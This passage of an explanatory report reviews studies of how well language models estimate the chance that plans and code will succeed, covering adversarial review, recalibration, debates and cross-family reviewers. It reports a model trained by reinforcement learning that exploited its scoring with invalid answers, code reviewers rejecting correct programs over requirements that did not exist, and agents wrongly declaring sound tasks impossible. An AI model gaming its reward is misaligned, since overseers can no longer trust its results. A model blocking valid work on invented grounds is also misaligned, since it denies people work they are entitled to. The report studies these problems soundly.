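| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

GPT's estimates fell almost equally for good and bad changes, and its AUROC did not improve. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad changes than for good ones, which suggests that their reviewers found real faults.

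Neither of those two differences was statistically significant. The comparison depends on only 27 successful tasks for Claude and 22 for Gemini. If the true differences are as large as the measured ones, a study would need roughly 270 tasks for Claude and 440 for Gemini to have an 80% chance of detecting them.

### Recalibration

For GPT, a simple statistical correction did far better than the adversarial review. Recalibration uses past estimates with known outcomes to convert a stated probability into a more realistic one. Kaddour and colleagues used a method called Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve. In a simple version:

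corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × stated probability))

The past outcomes determine a and b. If a is −2 and b is 2, a stated 90% becomes 45%, and a stated 60% becomes 31%. If the stated probabilities don't help predict success, b is close to zero and every task gets about the average success rate. As long as b is positive, the correction keeps the estimates in the same order, so AUROC stays the same.

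Recalibrating GPT's standard reviews gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for its adversarial reviews. The 0.01 may be too favourable, because Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether they fitted and tested the correction on different tasks, as CVS Health's software tutorial *Confidence Score Calibration Demo* does. If they had fitted it on 50 tasks and tested it on the other 50, the success rates of the two halves would typically have differed by about eight percentage points by chance. That would suggest an ECE of around 0.08, which is still much better than 0.30.

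GPT's standard reviews had an AUROC of only 0.58, so most of the corrected estimates were probably close to 35%. Better rankings require more information. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* proposes a method that uses features of an agent's whole run, not just its final stated confidence.

Recalibration is a form of outside view. It uses the reviewer's own earlier estimates as the reference class and adjusts a new estimate to match how often work with similar estimates succeeded. Flyvbjerg's uplifts correct cost estimates in much the same way.

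Suppose a reviewer gave each of 20 earlier clinic schedules about a 90% chance of being met, and the clinic met nine of them. The manager should then treat the reviewer's next 90% estimate as about 45%. With only 20 schedules, the true figure could plausibly be between 25% and 65%, and a correction learned from office moves may not suit a data migration. Unlike this correction, an adversarial review needs no past outcomes, so the manager can use it on her first project.

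### Broken tasks and finished code

The benchmark may understate how often the models succeeded. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests check for details that the task description never mentions, and some descriptions contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space when the hidden test required two. A reviewer who approved a correct solution to such a task would look overconfident.

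Other tests are so lenient that incomplete work passes. OpenAI's human reviewers judged this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while its automated process put the figure at 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. Some of the results counted as successes may therefore be failures.

A rough calculation shows how much wrongly rejected solutions could matter. Suppose the tests rejected correct work on 15 or 30 of the 100 tasks, and every measured success was real. Each cell gives the overconfidence in percentage points, first after a standard review and then after an adversarial one.

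| Model | As measured | 15 wrongly rejected | 30 wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 39, 26 | 24, 11 | 9, −4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55, 40 | 40, 25 | 25, 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34, 20 | 19, 5 | 4, −10 |

The standard reviewers would still be too optimistic in the extreme case where every broken task rejected correct work, but the adversarial reviewers would be slightly too pessimistic for GPT and Claude. Random grading errors would push AUROC towards 0.5, so the reviewers may be better at ranking changes than they appear.

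The other main limitation is that the reviewers examined finished code. An error such as a missing line already exists when the reviewer opens the file, but a schedule may contain no sign that the clinic's supplier will deliver late. The estimates made before the work are closer to judging a plan, but Kaddour and colleagues didn't test an adversarial version of those.

The models in the study are also no longer the newest. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that models became steadily better at finding bugs from February to July, and that the best agent caught 71.9% of them. The same agent's performance fell by up to 25.5% on the researchers' internal code. Reviewers of a clinic's private plan might also do worse than public tests suggest.

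### When both sides expect to win

Another way to challenge a schedule is to have one model defend it and another attack it. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 three-round policy debates among ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After writing each speech, a model privately stated its chance of winning.

This design can reveal overconfidence even if no one knows who won. Only one side can win, so the two sides' stated chances of winning should add up to about 100% and average 50%. The models' average stated chance was 72.9% at the start and 83.3% at the end. By the end, both sides put their chances at 75% or more in 61.7% of debates.

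The same thing happened when models debated copies of themselves, so differences in skill can't explain it. Their average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

A prompt that told each model to consider why it would win and why its opponent could win reduced the rise in confidence to about three points (from 67.0% to 70.1%). The starting estimates were still too high.

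The study can't show whether the more confident models won more often. Prasad and Nguyen tried other models as judges, but the judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The debaters also had to argue for an assigned side, which an adversarial reviewer doesn't have to do in the same way.

If the clinic's manager stages a debate about the schedule, she shouldn't take either debater's probability at face value. She could give the transcript to a fresh session that hasn't argued for either side and ask it for an estimate, although this remedy is untested.

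### Reviewers from another model family

A reviewer built on a different company's model might catch faults that the planner's model misses. Kaddour and colleagues tried this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini review each other's code.

| Code written by | Reviewer | Average estimate | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT | 74% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| GPT | Gemini | 91% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
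| Gemini | Gemini | 72% | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Gemini | GPT | 51% | 0.44 | 0.37 |

GPT gave the better-calibrated estimates for both sets of code, so the choice of reviewer mattered more than whether it came from a different family. Using a reviewer from a different family did not improve AUROC for either set, but 25 tasks are too few for a firm conclusion.

Agreement between different models is not strong evidence either. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. After adversarial reviews, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were correct on 38% of those.

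A much larger study gives more support for using a checker from a different model family. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of questions, including maths, puzzles and factual knowledge. One model answered a question, and another judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers measured the checker's value as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the share of all answers that were right. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the accepted answers are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points.

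Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in another family. The more a checker's own answers resembled those of the model it was checking, the more often it accepted wrong ones. Part of the advantage of using another family may come from strong checkers judging weaker models, which made more mistakes to catch.

Gains were larger on maths and logic than on factual questions, so a second model may be better at finding a clash in the clinic's schedule than at judging a delivery time, as may also be true of self-critique. The checkers gave only a verdict, so the study doesn't show whether a checker from a different model family gives better probabilities.

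Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, counted how many of 150 planted errors reviewers found in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. In one round, a fresh session of the same model found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, while two sessions of the original model found 64.

The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. On the tasks that allowed a comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better as a reviewer than the original model did reviewing its own work.

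Reviewers from other model families scored higher on the tutorials, which resemble a written plan more than code does. But the scoring may have favoured them, because the program checked the reviews for words that matched Korean descriptions of the planted errors, and many of the original model's reviews were in English.

Finding more faults also doesn't guarantee a better result. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a pilot with 20 pairs of coding sessions in which reviewers from other providers raised important issues, but the pilot did not measure whether the final software improved.

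### The cost of a review

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, an adversarial review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for a standard review. The adversarial reviewer took an average of 23.4 steps, such as opening or searching files, while the standard reviewer took 12.7.

The difference in cost is $29 for 100 tasks. With GPT, the extra spending only shifted the estimates uniformly. With Claude, it may have improved the ranking, since AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. But Claude's estimates before the work also had an AUROC of 0.64, and getting those doesn't require paying for the coding first.

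Checking the reported faults can take far longer than the review itself. In Song's experiment, only about 29% of the faults that GPT-5.4 reported matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real. If the clinic's manager receives ten warnings about her schedule and spends ten minutes on each, checking them takes 100 minutes.

The reviewer's severity labels would save the manager little of that time. Reviewers from other model families marked 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but they gave the same labels to 55% of the findings that matched no planted error. The manager could instead ask the reviewer to cite evidence for each fault, such as a line in the supplier's contract, and start with the warnings she can check in a minute.

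## When do these prompts make a model too pessimistic or too vague?

A prompt that reduces optimism may overcorrect and make estimates too pessimistic. It may also make the model hedge, either by moving every probability towards 50% or by listing many risks without giving a usable number. Most of the evidence on these failures comes from code reviews, forecasting questions and agents judging unfinished work, not from project plans.

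### How each failure would appear in data

Suppose a reviewer rates 100 plans. Fifty are promising, and 80% of those succeed. The other 50 are doubtful, and 20% of those succeed.

| Reviewer | Promising plans | Doubtful plans | Average estimate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.16 |
| Overcorrected | 65% | 5% | 35% | 0.18 |
| Pulled to the middle | 55% | 45% | 50% | 0.22 |

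All three reviewers rank the plans equally well, with an AUROC of 0.80. The overcorrected estimates average 35%, although half the plans succeed. The estimates that are too close to 50% have the correct average, so a researcher has to group plans with similar estimates and compare those estimates with the outcomes. Plans rated 55%, for example, succeed 80% of the time. A researcher can use past outcomes to correct both faults, by adding 15 points to the pessimistic estimates and moving the vague ones away from 50%. If the reviewer answers 50% for every plan, no correction can recover the ranking.

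A researcher can count the answers that contain no estimate, but generic risk lists are harder to score. These contain risks that fit any plan, such as "Staff may be unavailable", rather than specific ones such as "Dana is on leave in week 5". One test is to remove the names from the risk lists for ten plans and ask readers to match each list to its plan. If they are right only about one time in ten, the lists are generic.

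### Asking about failure instead of success

The wording of a question can make a model look more pessimistic even when it has the same information. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave 16 models 60 invented scenarios and asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. Their average sum was between 104% and 117% for 14 of the models, about 95% for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

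GPT-5.4-mini, for example, estimated the chance of success at about 57% on average and the chance of failure at about 56%. Someone who asked only about failure would conclude that success had a 44% chance, 13 points lower than the model's direct estimate. An adversarial reviewer who reports the chance of failure could therefore seem more cautious than one who reports the chance of success, even if the review found no problems.

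Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if its probabilities of success and failure add up to more than 100%, and pessimistic if they add up to less. This is misleading, because a model that gave every hopeless plan a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would count as neither. The scenarios also had no real outcomes to check the estimates against.

The same limitation affects their test of a warning. When they told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this, its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, but nobody can say whether the lower estimate was closer to the truth.

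### Finding faults in correct work

The clearest case of overcorrection comes from code review. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) collected more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked five models whether each solution met its requirements. One prompt required only a yes or no, another also required an explanation, and a third required an explanation and a fix.

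On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct solutions when it only had to answer yes or no, 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73% when it had to propose a fix as well. The effect depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose less, from 26% to 36%, and asking for an explanation alone slightly reduced false rejections for two of the five models on these tasks.

The reasons for the false rejections were often vague. Of the 4,190 that the researchers classified, 48% were based on an alleged logic error, often without an example that anyone could check. Another 14% were based on a requirement that didn't exist. A schedule review could have the same problems, such as a vague objection that "the timeline is unrealistic" or a complaint that the clinic lacks a disaster recovery plan nobody asked for.

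False alarms can also depend on which type of fault the model is looking for. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) examined reviews of written requirements, which resemble a plan more than code does. The model wrongly flagged about 45% of valid requirements on average when it judged "conformance", but none when it judged correctness. In *Self-Debias* (2026), which concerns social bias rather than estimates, generic self-correction prompts lowered scores by 0.7 to 1.3 points and made the model reject valid reasoning.

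### When a stricter reviewer pays

Rejecting some good plans may be worthwhile if the reviewer also stops enough bad ones. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 plans would succeed. Without a debiasing prompt, the reviewer approves 38 good plans and 52 bad ones. With the prompt, it approves 30 good plans and 20 bad ones.

The change gives up 8 successes and avoids 32 failures. If G is the gain from a good plan and L is the loss from a bad one, the change pays when:

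32 × L > 8 × G, or L > G/4

The next table shows the company's total result if each good plan earns $10,000, ignoring the cost of the reviews.

| Loss per bad plan | Approve everything | Original reviewer | Debiased reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $340,000 | $328,000 | $280,000 |
| $2,500 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| $10,000 | −$200,000 | −$140,000 | $100,000 |
| $20,000 | −$800,000 | −$660,000 | −$100,000 |

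With these numbers, the original reviewer is never the best choice. If a bad plan costs the company less than $2,500, it earns the most by approving every plan. Between $2,500 and $15,000, it does best with the debiased reviewer, and above $15,000 it should approve no plans.

The company may not need the debiasing prompt to get this improvement. If the original reviewer gives probabilities, raising the approval threshold might leave the same 30 good plans and 20 bad ones. The company should test this on past plans before paying for a second review.

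The same arithmetic applies to GPT-4o's code reviews. On the largest set of tasks, asking for an explanation stopped it from accepting 19 faulty programs but made it reject 267 more correct ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a faulty program does more than about 14 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. The set contained equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, so the ratio would have to be higher where faults are rarer.

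### Loss of confidence during a task

Models can also become too pessimistic without any attempt to debias them. Kaddour and colleagues asked for the chance of success at three points during their coding runs. Their monitoring prompt included questions about whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, but no warning about optimism or instruction to look for bugs.

| Model | True success rate | Estimate at 25% of steps | At 50% | At 75% |
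|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% |

Claude's estimate fell during 97% of its runs and ended ten points below the measured success rate of 27%. The lower estimates did little to help spot failures, because they fell by 46 points on successful runs and 38 points on failed ones. Claude's AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. If some of the hidden tests rejected correct work, the true success rate was higher than 27%, and Claude was too pessimistic by more than ten points.

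GPT's estimates also fell, which reduced its calibration error from 0.32 to 0.19, but its AUROC was 0.53 at both the first and last check. Gemini remained far too confident, but its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, so its later estimates contained some information about which runs would fail.

These results give the clinic's manager a reason not to cancel the migration just because the assistant's assessment becomes more pessimistic in week four. She could first give it the week-four status of earlier migrations that finished on time and check whether its assessments of those are pessimistic too.

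### The cost of stopping early

A pessimistic estimate does no harm until someone acts on it. Lin and colleagues used the recorded runs from *BAGEN* to calculate what would happen if an agent stopped as soon as it declared its task impossible. Stopping then would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | Checks on successful runs that wrongly said "impossible" |
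|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

GPT saved the most tokens but also gave the most false alarms. Gemini saved nearly as many tokens with fewer than half as many false alarms per check, so saving more tokens doesn't always require more false alarms. The savings were largest in Warehouse and SWE-bench and close to zero in Search-R1, where most runs ended before an alarm could help.

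The last column counts checks, not runs, and a long project may have many checks. If each weekly review had an independent 5% chance of wrongly declaring a sound project impossible, ten reviews would stop it about 40% of the time. In practice, false alarms are probably not independent, but requiring two in a row before stopping the project would be safer.

Early stopping is worthwhile only if it saves more than the lost successes are worth. Suppose 50 of 100 runs fail at a cost of $1 each, and early stopping halves that cost but loses three successes. It saves $25, so each lost success must be worth less than about $8.33. That may be true of a puzzle the agent can retry, but it is unlikely for a clinic's migration.

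Training can cause a more extreme failure. When Lin and colleagues trained a small model to estimate budgets using reinforcement learning alone, it either declared every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format that exploited the scoring. Training it on worked examples first prevented this.

### Estimates near the middle

A prompt can make a model's forecasts vague even if the model is usually overconfident. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), models were typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. But with a narrative prompt, two Claude Sonnet models gave a 50% chance to events that happened 80% of the time. In a premortem, the model also writes a story, so the effect might be similar, although the study didn't test this.

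Outside evidence may also make forecasts more cautious. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gave models news sources and prediction-market prices. For events that later happened, the models usually gave lower probabilities than the market did, and Llama 4 Scout did so even when market prices implied near certainty. This comparison leaves out events that didn't happen, where lower probabilities would have been better, so it can't show that the models were too cautious overall.

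One remedy is to move all forecasts away from 50% by a fixed formula:

new log-odds = √3 × old log-odds

This turns 70% into 81% and 30% into 19%, and leaves 50% unchanged. Statistical corrections of this kind significantly improved the forecasts in *AIA Forecaster*. When Yuan and colleagues applied this formula to their own forecaster, its Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.152 to 0.154, apparently because its forecasts didn't need to be moved further from 50%.

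The same forecaster may need different corrections for different questions. Murphy found that a model tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions but underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. A general instruction to be more cautious could also worsen agents' forecasts of their own running time, which are often too long already.

Vagueness also affects recommendations. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked how strongly the model would recommend acting and, separately, how strongly it would recommend not acting, each from 0 to 100. For six of the models, the two ratings added up to 13 to 69 points less than 100, so the models tended to support both options weakly. In the main experiment, 2% to 30% of answers were exactly 50%, depending on the model. Someone choosing a model for planning could quickly measure how often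 it gives this answer.

### How people respond to hedged advice

Hedged advice can improve decisions while making users less satisfied. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes two experiments. In the first, Kim et al. (2024), who are not the *InvThink* researchers, added first-person phrases of doubt to a search assistant's answers. Users' own answers became more accurate, but users were less confident in the assistant and less willing to act on its answers. In the second, Xu et al. (2025) found that players of a word game were more satisfied with plain advice from GPT than with advice containing extra hedges or extra confidence.

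Hedges are most useful on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this by adding hedges to exactly the answers known to be wrong. Users' acceptance of wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct answers hardly changed.

A real assistant doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. When the researchers instead placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct answers. Acceptance fell by 16 points on hedged wrong answers and by 18 points on correct answers overall. Neither change was statistically significant, but the pattern looks like a uniform drop in users' trust.

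In a schedule, a well-placed hedge expresses doubt about one task. A manager who reads "Cleaning the records could take two to five weeks because nobody has counted the duplicates" knows what to check, but she can't act on a disclaimer that all estimates are uncertain.

### Safeguards

Four safeguards could limit these problems, with different amounts of testing behind them.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Testing so far |
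|---|---|---|
| A range and a single best estimate | Vague answers | Partly tested: ranges alone, on agents' budgets |
| Evidence for each adjustment | Invented faults | Tested on code, using programs that can run |
| A success scenario as well as a failure | Overcorrection | Partly tested, on forecasts and debates |
| A trial on plans known to be sound | Undetected overcorrection | Used to measure reviewers of code and requirements |

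The manager could tell the model, "Give your single best estimate in weeks, then a range that should contain the true duration eight times in ten." Requiring a best estimate keeps the model from giving only a vague range, and the range shows how much to trust the estimate.

A range can still be too wide to use. Lin and colleagues gave a range no points if it missed the true figure. If it contained the true figure, they scored it as follows, with zero as the minimum:

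score = 1 − (width of range / true figure)

If a migration takes 10 weeks, a range of 8 to 12 scores 0.6, while a range of 2 to 14 scores zero. Training experiments show why width matters. A model trained to give narrow ranges included the true figure only 26% of the time. One trained to give very wide ranges included it more than 90% of the time, but the midpoints of its ranges were typically off by 170%.

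Asking a model for more than a range and a best estimate may make its estimates less accurate. In experiments on artificial judgement problems, Jhang found that asking a model to attach weights to several candidate estimates raised its average errors by about two to four percentage points. He didn't test the simpler request.

Jin and Chen tested a strict version of the rule that each adjustment needs evidence. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions through a set of tests. They overruled the rejection if the original passed and the fix either changed nothing that mattered or made things worse. Across the five models, false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on one set of tasks and from 69.0% to 28.9% on another. In some cases, the models also accepted a few more faulty programs.

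These gains are probably larger than a planner could expect, because the filter used the benchmark's own tests, which come close to being an answer key, and a schedule has no such tests. The manager can still require a source for every extra week. If the assistant adds two weeks for duplicate records, it should point to a count of duplicates in a trial export.

This rule could bring the optimism back if she applies it too strictly. Planners can't have specific evidence for problems they haven't thought of, so the record of past overruns should count as evidence for a general allowance for unforeseen problems.

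A balanced prompt would ask both how the migration could finish in week six and how it could miss that date. The premortem that Schoenegger and colleagues tested on public events included both a success story and a failure story, and the average forecast rose slightly. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, models' confidence grew less when they were asked to consider why either side might win. Neither experiment compared the balanced prompt with one that described only failure. Two equally vivid stories might also lead the model to answer 50%, which is another reason to ask for the probability in a fresh session.

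The test suggested for self-critique, which uses a finished project's schedule that proved accurate, works for any stricter prompt. A manager can run the prompt on several plans that met their deadlines without extra staff or a smaller scope, and on some that failed. If the model's estimates of success fall equally for both groups, the prompt has made it more pessimistic without helping it tell sound plans from unsound ones.

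A plan that met its deadline may have been lucky, so a sound plan doesn't need a rating close to 100%. Small trials can also be too reassuring, because a reviewer that wrongly rejects one sound plan in ten still has about a 12% chance of approving all 20 sound plans in a trial.
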